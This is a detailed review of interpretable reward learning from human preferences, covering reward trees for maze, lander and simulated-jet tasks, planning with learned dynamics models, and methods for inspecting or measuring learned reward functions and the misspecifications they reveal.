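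Even so, many methods have had less human evaluation than a survey of 62 people. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review covering 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half of the proposed preference-based methods had been tried on anyone other than the authors. Their own study had eight participants and was also offline. In his 2024 thesis, Bewley lists thorough evaluations with users in real-world domains as future work.

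### The maze agent that stopped too soon

The offline failure in FoodLava resulted from a gap in the data combined with a flat reward. The tree learned from the survey labels had one leaf that assigned a large positive reward to the whole upper third of the maze, although the food takes up only one corner of that area.

Suppose an agent needs 60 steps to reach the upper third and another 30 to reach the food. Whether it stops as soon as it enters the upper third or continues to the food, it spends the remaining 140 steps in the high-reward leaf, so its learned return is the same. Under the true reward, it earns 0 for those steps if it stops and about 110 if it continues. The true score therefore makes the agent look worse than it was, since it gives no credit for getting close to the food.

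The survey participants had few chances to reject a trajectory that stopped short, because the pilot rarely did so. An online loop tends to expose the mistake, because once the agent starts to loiter in the upper third, its own trajectories enter the comparisons, and a person will prefer one that reaches the food. A leaf's reward is an average over steps, and a loitering agent spends 140 steps in the region before the food, compared with 30 for an agent on its way there. A few rejected loiterers can therefore outweigh many successful trajectories. The region outside the food then loses its high reward, and a test that separates that region from the food begins to reduce the error.

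Bewley and Lecue recommend either learning the reward online or rebalancing the data. In FoodLava, the online oracle runs ended slightly better than the offline ones. But the offline oracle did far better than the survey on the same trajectories, so missing data does not fully explain the survey's worse result. The survey's random choice of pairs and the inconsistency of its 62 judges may both have contributed.

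### Fixing the reward too early

An online loop corrects mistakes in the reward only while someone is still labelling. In the first two runs with a human participant, Bewley and Lecue used the same schedule as with the oracle and stopped updating the reward after 100 attempts. The agent then trained for another 300 attempts in FoodLava and 100 in Lunar Lander.

In both tasks the agent soon scored high on the learned reward. After the reward was frozen, further training on it gradually lowered the agent's true return because the reward was only partly right.

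In FoodLava, the leaf with the highest reward was in the right place but extended beyond the edges of the food, so the agent headed for it but sometimes stopped short of the food. In Lunar Lander, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed. The agent descended fast all the way to the ground, which the simulator counted as a crash. A few comparisons between fast and gentle landings might have corrected this while the person was still labelling, but no labels were left by the time the agent had fully learned to descend fast.

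Bewley and Lecue then repeated both runs with the same budget of about 600 labels spread over more of the training:

| Task and run | Attempts with labelling | Attempts on the fixed reward | What the final tree rewarded most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoodLava, first run | 100 | 300 | An area larger than the food | Sometimes stopped short of the food |
| FoodLava, second run | 300 | 100 | A smaller area inside the food | Reliably entered the food |
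| Lunar Lander, first run | 100 | 100 | Being near the ground at any speed | Hit the ground fast |
| Lunar Lander, second run | 190 | 10 | Descending slowly | Slowed down and landed softly |

The second tree for Lunar Lander was quite different from the first. It rewarded a slow vertical speed and penalized descending faster than 0.55, and the agent gradually slowed as it lost height. In both tasks, the true return almost matched that of the pilot, which had trained on the true reward, and did not drop at the end.

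The longer labelling period is a plausible reason for the improvement, because the participant could react to each new habit as the agent developed it. But the participant had also seen the first failures and knew what to look out for. There was only one run per setting, and the second runs left the agent less time to exploit any remaining errors. The absence of a decline in Lunar Lander means little, because the agent had only ten attempts on the fixed reward. FoodLava is better evidence, with 100 attempts.

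The oracle runs also used a reward fixed after 100 attempts in these two tasks, but their average results were close to those of the offline runs, so this schedule does not always lead to failure. An oracle computes the exact return of each trajectory, including the penalty of 100 for a crash, while a person watching two videos may miss how hard a craft touched down. A person may therefore need to label more skilled behaviour to draw the same boundary.

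Several newer methods try to learn a reward that remains useful after people stop labelling. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) starts from scores that people give while they watch the agent in real time. It turns scores given close together in time into comparisons, since a person's standards may drift over a longer session, and combines the rewards learned from several people. The agent can then continue training on the combined reward without new scores.

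Cao and colleagues start from a hand-written reward and use labels to learn a correction to it. Five volunteers gave 400 labels for a simulated window-opening task, 20 after every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps. The agent learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained with PEBBLE, a common method that learns the whole reward from labels. The hand-written part presumably helps where labels are sparse, although it can introduce errors.

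Keeping a person involved for longer takes more of their time, and they spend much of it waiting. For one of their simulated flying tasks, Bewley and colleagues found that soft actor-critic needed about 50,000 attempts, or nine hours of computing, to match what an agent that plans ahead could do in 200 attempts. With soft actor-critic, a person labelling throughout would spend more than a working day on the task and wait several minutes between batches, whereas the planning agent finished in an hour or less.

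## Flying a simulated jet on a learned reward

Bewley and Lecue tested reward trees on tasks with two to nine numbers in the state, and they did not train a neural network reward for comparison. Bewley and colleagues made that comparison on a simulated fast jet, whose state has 37 numbers. They had pilot training in mind. Experienced pilots recognise good handling when they see it but cannot always explain what makes it good. A reward tree learned from their preferences could score a trainee's flight and show the reasons for the score, and an agent trained on the tree could demonstrate how to fly. Thales, an aerospace and defence company, supported the work, and one of its engineers wrote the first version of the simulator. The experiments first appeared in a 2022 report, and the 2023 paper on aircraft handling revises that account.

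### The simulator and its three tasks

The agent flies one jet, and a second jet serves as a reference. The state gives the position, orientation, velocity and acceleration of both. An action is four numbers that set the demands for pitch, roll, yaw and thrust. The simulator accepts a new action about once per second, after 25 steps of a simplified physics calculation that includes gravity and air resistance. In their 2022 report, Bewley and colleagues call the simulator a proof of concept and do not claim that it is realistic.

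| Task | What the agent has to do | Steps per attempt | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Turn around and join a jet that is flying straight and level in the opposite direction | 20 | Penalties for distance, for moving apart and for not matching the other jet's tilt |
| Chase | Stay close behind a jet that turns at random, without flying too low | 20 | Penalties for the wrong distance, for pointing away from the other jet, for rolling and for low altitude |
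| Land | Approach a runway, where the reference jet marks the ideal landing position | Up to 25 | Eleven weighted penalties, including g-force and thrust, and four fixed ones, including one for touching the ground before the runway |

The true reward for Chase is

reward = −( |distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50 )

The line-of-sight error is the angle between the direction the agent's jet points and the direction to the other jet. If the jets are 45 units apart, the line-of-sight error is 0.5 and the roll is 0.2, the reward is −(25 + 5 + 1) = −31. Below an altitude of 50, it would be −131. One step below that limit lowers the total reward as much as flying 5 units too far from the other jet for the whole attempt.

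The learned rewards are computed from 30 features that Bewley and colleagues defined with aerospace engineers. These features condense the 78 numbers that describe each step (the state before, the action and the state after) into quantities such as altitude, closing speed, roll angle and g-force. Thirteen of them measure change since the previous step. Some features overlap heavily. For example, the distance between the jets and their horizontal distance will usually rise and fall together. This overlap gives a tree many chances to test a feature that only correlates with the one that matters.

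The 30 features cover everything in the three true rewards, so part of the learner's task is to find the few that those rewards use. Real pilots might care about something that none of the features measures, and the experiments don't test that case.

### Planning with a learned model

The earlier agents learned a policy through trial and error on the current reward. For the jet, Bewley and colleagues used PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), an algorithm that Chua, Calandra and colleagues presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). A PETS agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and uses it to plan each action instead of relying on a policy network.

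The dynamics model consists of several neural networks, five in the jet experiments. Each network predicts a range of possible next states to allow for randomness in the world. In the original design, each network also trains on a different random sample of the data, so their predictions differ most where data is scarce. When a plan relies on such a part of the state space, the predictions are widely scattered, and the planner averages the reward over them.

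At each step, the jet's agent plans as follows:

1. It draws 20 random sequences of ten actions, which cover about ten seconds of flight.
2. The dynamics model predicts the states that each sequence would lead to, and the reward tree gives a reward for each predicted step.
3. The agent adds up the rewards, picks the five best sequences and moves the distribution it draws from halfway towards them.
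4. It repeats this for ten rounds, carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, and plans again from the new state one second later.

The agent considers 200 sequences for every action and 4,000 in a 20-step attempt. Replanning keeps small prediction errors from building up, and in Chase it lets the agent respond when the other jet turns unexpectedly.

Separating prediction from reward helps when the reward keeps changing. A new batch of labels changes the tree but not gravity or air resistance, so the dynamics model remains valid and the agent can use the new tree in its next plan. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in the earlier experiments, stores estimates of future reward that go out of date whenever the tree changes. Bewley and colleagues also expected the separation to lower the risk that the agent settles too early on one way of flying or learns to manipulate the process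 that sets its reward.

In this simulator, the researchers could finish training the dynamics model before reward learning began. They recorded 100,000 steps of random flying, trained the model's five networks on them and never updated the networks again. This worked because the model's predictions also held for skilled flying, which would not be true of every task. A robot that moves at random may never pick anything up, so its model would have no data on how a held object behaves.

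The 250-fold reduction in attempts relative to soft actor-critic comes from Follow, the only task on which Bewley and colleagues compared the two algorithms. Soft actor-critic did poorly in 200 attempts, and a higher learning rate made it unstable. The 250-fold figure excludes the random flying, which adds another 5,000 attempts. PETS used about 104,000 simulated steps in total and soft actor-critic about a million, so the reduction in steps was closer to tenfold. The 250-fold figure is still the relevant one for a person giving labels, because the random flying can take place before they arrive.

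A flat reward is in one respect harder to deal with when planning. Soft actor-critic's estimates of future reward can lead an agent towards a distant, better leaf. The PETS agent adds up rewards over only the next ten steps, so its candidate sequences all tie if none reaches a different leaf in that time.

### The oracle regret ratio

Returns in the three tasks are on different scales, so Bewley and colleagues compare rewards with the oracle regret ratio. It uses the true returns of three agents. One plans with the true reward, one plans with the learned reward, and one acts at random:

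ratio = (true-reward agent − learned-reward agent) / (true-reward agent − random agent)

A ratio of 0 means that nothing was lost by learning the reward, and a ratio of 1 means that the agent did no better than chance. For example, if the three agents have average returns of −300, −340 and −1,300, the ratio is 40/1,000 = 0.04. (The 2022 report describes the ratio in terms of median returns and the 2023 paper in terms of averages, but they give identical results.)

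Each run used 1,000 error-free labels from an oracle and 200 trajectories, and the reward was updated after every attempt. The neural network reward had three layers of 256 units and was trained in the same online loop. The new tree uses the fewest-errors rule to select tests, and the old tree uses the least-variance rule. The table gives the median ratio over ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

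| Task | Neural network | New tree | Old tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | .000 (−.010) | .120 (.057) | .284 (.158) |
| Chase | −.030 (−.051) | .040 (−.011) | .126 (.065) |
| Land | .014 (−.030) | .050 (.011) | .062 (.010) |

The networks performed almost as well as the true reward. The new trees fell short of it by 4% to 12% of the gap between the true reward and random flying. Their median results were better than the old trees' on every task, although on Land the difference was small and the best runs were nearly equal. The new trees also grew more gradually, while the old ones tended to expand rapidly in the first attempts, when there were too few labels to justify so many tests. Both kinds ended with about 20 leaves, which is small enough to read.

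The ratio is negative when an agent with a learned reward earns more true reward than the agent that plans with the true reward. This can happen because the planner looks only ten seconds ahead and tries a limited number of sequences, so it can miss a manoeuvre whose benefit comes later. A learned reward may indicate that benefit earlier. In Chase, for instance, the true reward does not depend on closing speed, but a learned reward that penalises moving apart can steer the planner towards the other jet sooner. Bewley and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Chance may account for some of the smaller negative values. The network's result on Chase is more convincing because it is a median of ten runs, though an unlucky estimate for the true-reward agent would lower every ratio for that task.

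The gap between the networks and the new trees shrinks from .120 on Follow to .070 on Chase and .036 on Land. The true reward for Follow is a plain weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate with steps. The other two rewards have more terms and include sudden jumps, such as the penalty below an altitude of 50. A tree can reproduce such a jump exactly with a single threshold test. Bewley and colleagues therefore suggest that trees catch up as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear. Three tasks are limited evidence for this trend, especially since they also differ in length, required manoeuvres and how predictable the other jet is.

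### How the jets flew

Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights for each task and type of reward to see what the ratios mean in practice. They used the best of the ten runs in each case, so the plots show what each method can achieve rather than a typical run.

Agents using the new trees flew much like those using the true reward. In Follow, the jet made a single banked turn and levelled out slightly earlier than with the true reward. These flights were almost indistinguishable from the network's, even though the tree had a clearly worse ratio. In Land, the jet descended gradually and usually kept its nose close to level, but its roll varied more than with the true reward. All the learned rewards led to a somewhat higher approach.

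The old trees caused more visible problems. In Follow, the jet sometimes failed to reach the other jet or did not straighten up after the turn. In Chase, some low-flying jets never closed the distance, and in Land, the jet descended later and less smoothly.

The altitude limit in Chase is the closest thing to a safety rule in these tasks. With the best new tree, the jet broke it in 8 of 500 flights, or 1.6%. The tree itself includes the limit. *Reward Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk abstract by Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2023), has a diagram that shows a test at an altitude of 50.0. The agent had learned to fly just above the limit, which leaves little room for an error in the dynamics model or a poor plan.

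Such breaches barely affect the average. If each of the eight flights had spent five steps below the limit, the penalties would total 4,000 points, or 8 points per flight averaged over all 500. By comparison, a jet that stays 20 units too far from its target loses 400 points in a single flight. The tree with these breaches had a ratio of −.011, slightly better than the true reward, so an agent can have a good ratio and still break a rule that matters more than average performance.

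### Better at predicting labels, no better at flying

On Follow and Land, the new trees predicted the preference labels more accurately than the neural networks did, but the networks still led to better flying. This mismatch arises partly because the comparison favours the trees. The fewest-errors rule chooses every test to reduce the number of wrong predictions, while the networks minimise the negative log-likelihood. Accuracy was also measured on the training labels, and a reward that fits those well may still be inaccurate on new flights.

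Predicting labels and planning also require different things from a reward. Each label compares two complete recorded flights, which often differ a lot, while the planner compares short sequences that start from the same state and may differ only slightly. Suppose that a tree for Follow has one leaf for all distances between 40 and 60. The tree can easily rank a recorded flight that stayed mostly below 40 against one that stayed mostly above 60. But it gives the same reward to a plan that keeps the jet 42 units away and one that keeps it 58 units away, so the agent isn't rewarded for getting those 16 units closer. A network's reward usually changes with distance within that range, so it can distinguish the two plans even if it gets a few more labels wrong.

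The sizes of the rewards also affect the planner's choices, though not the number of wrong labels. If the tree gives a dangerous region only a slightly lower reward than a safe one, the planner may choose a path through the dangerous region for a small gain elsewhere.

Bewley and colleagues tested the rewards more directly on 200 separate flights per task. They generated the flights with the true reward but varied the planning effort at random, from 1 to 50 rounds and from 4 to 50 sequences per round, so the flights ranged from nearly optimal to barely better than random. They measured how well each learned reward agreed with the true one on single steps and on the ranking of whole flights. The ranking measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of flight pairs that the two rewards rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order.

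The new trees generally agreed with the true reward better than the old trees did, and the networks were sometimes slightly better than the new trees, but not always. A reward could rank flights well while being less accurate about single steps, which fits the explanation above. Bewley and colleagues found that rewards whose rankings were further from the oracle's tended to produce worse agents, though there were exceptions.

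### Fewer and worse labels

The main experiments gave the learner 1,000 perfect labels. A pilot would probably give fewer and make mistakes, so Bewley and colleagues varied four conditions, with five runs for each setting:

- **Number of labels.** Performance did not drop much with 250 labels instead of 1,000, and more than 1,000 brought little improvement.
- **Number of trajectories.** The pattern was the same with 50 trajectories instead of 200.
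- **Mistakes.** The oracle sometimes preferred the worse flight. Performance held up until about 20% of its labels were wrong.
- **Short-sightedness.** The oracle gave less weight to earlier steps, like a viewer who mostly remembers how a flight ended. With a discount of 0.9 per step, for example, the first of 20 steps would count 14% as much as the last. Both kinds of reward coped well with this.

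The networks remained better in most of these settings, but the gap tended to narrow as conditions got harder. The exception was the ranking of flights when the oracle made mistakes. Bewley and colleagues conclude that trees are at least as robust to poor data as networks, and perhaps slightly more so. This is plausible, since a tree with about 20 leaves is less able to fit mistaken labels than a network with tens of thousands of weights. The differences are averages over three tasks with five runs each, so any slight advantage for trees in robustness is uncertain.

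The result for labels is the most useful in practice. At ten labels a minute, the rate Bewley and Lecue assumed, 1,000 labels would take a pilot an hour and 40 minutes, and 250 would take 25 minutes.

The tolerance for 20% errors is less reassuring than it looks because the oracle, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, errs mostly on pairs of flights that are almost equally good. If a gap of 20 points leads to mistakes 27% of the time, a gap of 100 points leads to them less than 1% of the time. The oracle will therefore hardly ever prefer a flight that spent several seconds below the altitude limit to an otherwise similar one that did not. A person might do so regularly, for instance if altitude is hard to judge from the video. Collecting more labels does not average out such regular mistakes, and these tests did not include them.

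### No labels from pilots

An oracle provided every label in the aircraft experiments, although the 2023 paper's title mentions human feedback. Bewley and colleagues explain that collecting enough labels from pilots for several tasks would have been expensive and hard to organise. In 2022 they planned to use real human preferences about aircraft handling in follow-up work, and in 2023 they still listed this as future work. They also wanted to learn a separate tree for each expert, so that readers could compare the trees to see where the experts disagree.

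There is no sign that the trial with pilots took place. In the abstract of his January 2024 thesis, Bewley mentions real human feedback only for the four benchmark tasks of the earlier study, and describes the aircraft work separately as an industrial use case. An April 2024 copy of his *CV* lists the 2023 aircraft paper but no later study with pilots.

The closest evidence from human labels comes from work on small drones with neural network rewards. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops. One person compared pairs of clips and gave 1,000 usable labels, as many as in the jet experiments. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew the loops in simulation and then on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The researchers also taught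 the drone a vertical figure of eight, using labels from the same person and no hand-written reward.

Merk and colleagues had also written a reward formula for the loops, like the oracle formulas for the jet. Excluding ties, the formula agreed with the person who labelled the pairs on 561 of 924, or 60.7%, where guessing would give 50%. That person had designed the formula, so a misunderstanding of the task cannot explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues attribute it to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are hard to put into a formula that scores one moment at a time. Some of the disagreement may also come from inconsistent answers, because the clips lasted only 1.25 seconds and many pairs may have looked alike.

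Either way, the disagreement is about twice the 20% error rate that the jet experiments could tolerate. If pilots' preferences differ that much from a plausible formula, success with an oracle is little evidence of how well a tree would reproduce them. The drone results show that such preferences can still train a capable agent, at least with a neural network as the reward. A tree with 20 leaves might have more trouble with smoothness and timing, since it scores each step separately and can use only the features it has.

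Pilots would also have less information than the oracle did. Merk and colleagues observe that a person watching a clip can see the drone's path but not its rotation rates or energy use, and that the person's judgement depends on the camera angle. The oracle for Land penalises g-force, thrust and changes in thrust, which a pilot watching a replay from outside could estimate only roughly. Merk and colleagues suggest showing several views or adding information about the controls to the display.

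## What can be learned by reading the reward

Plots of an agent's flights don't show why it flies as it does. If a jet keeps losing its target, either the learned reward or the planning may be at fault. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give this as a reason to examine the reward directly. They also argue that a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it, and borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot predict the driver's next turn, but knows that the car will end up at the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect policies to become harder to read as agents become more capable, while people's goals stay about as complicated as they are now.

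### A car rewarded for facing away from its goal

In RoboCar, the task of driving around obstacles to a goal, agents trained on the survey's preference labels sometimes reached the goal, but at other times they drove straight ahead and made no move towards it. Bewley and Lecue found the cause by reading the reward tree, whose rules amount to this:

| Distance to the goal | Other conditions | Reward |
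|---|---|---|
| Below 1.16 | None | Highest |
| 1.16 to 5.84 | None | Positive but smaller |
| Above 5.84 | More than about 1.7 above or below the starting point on the map | Negative |
| Above 5.84 | Inside that corridor, facing more than about 124° away from the goal | Positive |
| Above 5.84 | Inside that corridor, facing any other way | Negative |

The rewards near the goal are sensible. Far from the goal, the car loses reward when it faces the goal and gains reward when it faces away.

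Bewley and Lecue traced both faults to the recordings people compared. The car always starts facing right, which makes goals on the right easier to reach. Most successful recordings therefore show the car driving straight ahead and rarely leaving a narrow corridor, so the algorithm learned to penalise leaving it.

The rule about facing away arose because many successful cars first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and got stuck. If a stuck car faces the goal for 150 of its 200 steps, it adds 150 low-value steps to the leaf for facing the goal. A successful car may add only a few high-value steps to that leaf before it gets close and moves to a better one. Because the two angle thresholds are almost symmetric (−2.15 and 2.18 radians), Bewley and Lecue concluded that the rule reflected a regular feature of the task.

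A test on the car's contact sensor would have penalised collisions directly. Bewley and Lecue are not sure why the algorithm didn't use one, but suspect that the survey participants didn't consistently mark collisions down.

The tree also helps explain how the agent learned. Multiplying the number of steps in each leaf by the leaf's reward gives a learning curve for each rule. In the run examined, the agent had learned by attempt 50 to avoid the penalties for leaving the corridor. After that it explored little and mostly collected the moderate rewards for facing away. Visits to the goal grew slowly, peaked around attempt 700 of 1,000, and then declined. Attempts 950 and 975 both ranked in the top 10% by learned reward, but in one the car approached its goal and in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

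This diagnosis came after the agents had failed. A reader who saw the tree beforehand might have approved it, since it gives its highest reward for reaching the goal.

Bewley and Lecue also used the trees to follow how a reward improved during learning. In one FoodLava run with an oracle, the algorithm split a leaf, merged it again and then split it at a better threshold between the eighth and tenth batches of labels. The final high-reward leaf started at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically. The food itself starts at 8 in both directions.

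None of the trees learned from human labels contained a test on an action, such as a lander's throttle setting. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this, but it fits an earlier suggestion that people focus more on situations than on actions when they teach. Throttle settings may also be hard to judge from a video.

### Tracing a rule back to its labels

For the jets, Bewley and colleagues traced a rule back to individual preference labels. They examined the best of their ten trees for Chase, the task of staying close behind a turning jet without flying too low. The tree has 17 leaves and uses all four features of the true reward, mostly in the right direction. Its rewards correlated with the true rewards at 0.903 over all recorded steps.

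One rule gives a low reward to altitudes below 50. The region it covers contains 30 recorded steps from four flights. To find out why its reward was so much lower than that of the region just above 50, Bewley and colleagues looked up the 49 labels that compared flights through the two regions. In every case, the oracle had preferred the flight that did not go below 50.

Anyone who doubts the rule can replay those flights, which is an advantage over a network. But the 49 labels are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all involve the same four low flights. If those flights had also shared another fault, such as excessive roll, every label would fit that explanation too. Here the rule is known to be right only because the oracle's formula contains the same limit.

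The same tree has several faults:

- **A missing distinction.** The true reward is best at a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the lowest distance in any test is 43.3. The tests on distance therefore treat 40 and 20 as equally good. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few labels compared flights at close range.
- **Irrelevant features.** Some tests use features that the true reward does not contain, such as closing speed. These may be harmless or even helpful, since this tree led to slightly better flying than the true reward did.
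- **A leaf based on one moment.** One leaf contains a single recorded step, at which the jets were more than 73 units apart. The step got undeserved credit because it belonged to the eighth-best flight in the data.

Bewley and colleagues also turned the tree's output for one 20-step flight into a short text. The flight passed through four leaves. Its reward rose over the first 16 steps as the jet closed to between 43.3 and 73 units, then dropped sharply when the jet fell below the altitude limit. A trainee pilot could use such a text to understand a score. The text doesn't explain why the agent flew too low, because that also depends on the planner and its predictions.

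### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

RoboCar's faulty reward produced visibly bad driving. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown describe a fault that is harder to notice. CartPole's true reward is 1 for each step in which the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. An oracle compared short clips of a cart moving at random, and a differentiable tree with three nodes learned a reward from these comparisons.

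The tree had only two inputs, so Kalra and Brown could draw each node as a map of cart position against pole angle. The maps showed that nearly all the branching depended on the angle, and that no boundary matched the limits of the track. A randomly moving cart usually drops its pole long before it reaches the edge, so the labels contained little information about position.

Agents trained on this reward still did well from the usual starting position near the centre, because a cart that balances its pole there tends to stay on the track. Kalra and Brown then started the cart at the edge. The table gives interquartile mean scores out of 200:

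| Starting position | Tree, soft output | Tree, hard output | Neural network reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 200 | 200 | 179.5 | 200 |
| At the edge | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 185.3 |

When the cart started at the edge, the agents with learned rewards balanced the pole but let the cart leave the permitted range. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the agents behave well under training conditions, which hides the error in the reward. The tree and network rewards both had this fault. The researchers could see it in the tree before training any agents, but had to train agents to find it in the network. However, they already knew that the data was biased, and chose the edge starts to expose the problem.

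They found a similar fault in Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Sorting game frames by the top node's branch probability put frames with many missing bricks at one end and frames with few at the other. They found no sign that the tree detected the ball hitting a brick, which is what earns points.

Rewarding the agent for bricks missing from the wall encourages much the same play as rewarding it for hitting them, since it has to hit bricks to make them disappear. But Breakout puts up a new wall once the player has cleared the old one, so this reward would fall just when a very good agent had succeeded.

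The learned reward had a worse error in Beam Rider, a shooting game. One node gave a reward of 1 to frames in which a shot seemed about to hit an enemy ship, but 0 to frames with the yellow flash that marks a destroyed ship. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree had apparently associated the flash with losing a life. Kalra and Brown noticed this before training any agents.

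Many of the trained agents moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing, as did agents trained on a network reward. A person who read the tree would have had reason to expect a problem, but probably couldn't have predicted this one, because a reward for imminent hits could just as well produce an agent that keeps lining up shots.

### Explaining a network reward afterwards

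Researchers can also examine a network reward, but only indirectly. Michaud and colleagues tried three techniques on networks that take images as input. A saliency map shows how strongly the reward responds to a tiny change in each pixel. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when one patch of the image is blurred. Counterfactual inputs are images that a researcher makes by hand to test a guess about how the network works.

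The reward networks learned directly from the true reward of each step, which is much easier than learning from preferences. Even so, one network learned a strange rule in a small maze where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The network received images from before and after each move, and needed both to tell whether the agent had just covered the goal. The saliency map showed that it used almost only the image from after the move.

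Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was rewarding the absence of a visible goal, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They confirmed this with handmade images. The reward was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, even though the agent had not reached it, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even though the agent had just reached the first.

The researchers then trained agents in a maze with two goals, where the network's rewards were clearly wrong. These agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned slightly more than anything else. The learned reward would fail badly in a maze with an object that deletes all the goals, since the agent would head for that object.

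The results for Seaquest, a submarine game, were similarly hard to interpret. The occlusion map showed that the network mostly used the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns points. Without the display, the network's output became much noisier, but agents trained on that output still scored 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. With the display, these scores were 712 and 1,746, respectively.

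A saliency or occlusion map therefore shows what the reward responds to, but not what an agent will do. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs but not the best behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the two best states barely changes the outputs but may change the behaviour completely. Michaud and colleagues warn that these techniques could create a false sense of security. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents and found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective. It recommends using the maps to suggest hypotheses, as Michaud and colleagues did in the maze.

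Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, start from the fact that many different rewards lead to the same best behaviour. Their program searches among them for one that is easier to read. It replaces the reward r for a move from state s to state s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for one that depends on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The program chooses Φ to make most rewards close to zero, or to make the reward change smoothly over time.

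For example, Lunar Lander's reward is mostly the change in a running score. Without discounting, a suitable potential function Φ cancels these changes and leaves a single reward at the end, equal to the final score plus a bonus of 100 or minus a penalty of 100. This single reward is much easier to read than 300 separate numbers.

In simple mazes, Jenner and Gleave hid a known reward under complicated potentials, and their program recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on rewards learned from preferences, where the goal became somewhat more visible but the rewards still looked very noisy. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise is probably real error in what the network learned. The simplified reward has the same best policy as the original, but the two may not be equally easy to learn from, so a training algorithm may produce different agents from them.

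A simpler approach is to fit a decision tree to a reward network and read the tree, but Michaud and colleagues object that the network may have faults the tree does not reproduce. Learning the reward as a tree avoids this problem but may reduce performance, which *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) gives as the reason to explain rewards after training instead.

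### Measuring a reward instead of reading it

Researchers can also compare two reward functions with a single number. EPIC, a widely used distance, ignores differences in scale and potential shaping, which do not change the optimal behaviour. It can show that a learned reward is correct only by comparing it with the true reward, as Michaud and colleagues and Jenner and Gleave both point out, and the true reward is not available in real use.

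Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's preferences as the standard instead. Their trajectory alignment coefficient, a version of the Kendall's τ ranking measure used in the jet experiments, measures how closely the reward's rankings of trajectory pairs match the person's. It adjusts for ties and ranges from −1 to 1.

Their driving example shows why such a check is useful even when the reward is short enough to read. A successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. These numbers look reasonable, but a driver who succeeds nine times out of ten and crashes once earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, and most people would disagree. If a person ranks the four options as success, parked, the risky driver and a certain crash, the reward agrees on five of the six pairs and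 the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The coefficient shows that something is wrong, so the reader can look for the number that causes it, but it covers only the pairs that someone has compared.

### How well other people can read a reward

The researchers who learned the reward trees also inspected them, and they knew the true rewards. The 62 survey participants supplied labels for RoboCar but did not examine the resulting tree. How much this matters depends on the fault:

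| Task | Fault in the reward | What a reader needs to know to notice it | Visible in normal behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCar | Rewards facing away from the goal | The purpose of the task | Yes |
| Chase | No distinction between distances below 43.3 | That the ideal distance is 20 | Barely |
| CartPole | Hardly uses the cart's position | That the track has limits | No |
| Breakout | Rewards missing bricks | How the game awards points | Not obviously |
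| Beam Rider | Gives 0 for destroying a ship | What the yellow flash means | Yes |

An outsider should easily notice a plainly wrong rule, like the one in RoboCar. A missing rule is harder to notice because the reader has to think of it first. An experienced pilot might notice that the Chase tree doesn't include a distance of 20, but a pilot who could list every such requirement would have little need to teach the reward by comparing flights.

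Readers may also wrongly reject a reward that works. Someone might reject the Chase tree because it contains irrelevant tests on closing speed, although the agent trained with it was excellent.

The best evidence on independent readers comes from weighted sums of features, which are simpler than trees. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, suggest four ways to measure whether someone understands a reward. The person can describe in their own words what the robot cares about, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate the best behaviour. For a demonstration, the score is

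1 − (best possible return − return of the demonstration) / best possible return

If the best possible return is 50 and the person's demonstration earns 40, the score is 40/50, or 0.8. This measure matters because people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to work out the best plan, as Sanneman and Shah observe.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) tested several ways of explaining rewards to people. Rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more mental effort. Showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, which is encouraging for readable rewards, but the full information also increased their workload. Abstractions, which combine several features into a broader concept, came second for understanding and reduced the workload when the reward was complex. A tree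 with 17 leaves may be harder to understand than a weighted sum of the same features, because the effect of one test depends on the others. Showing readers a summary first, and the full tree on request, might therefore help.

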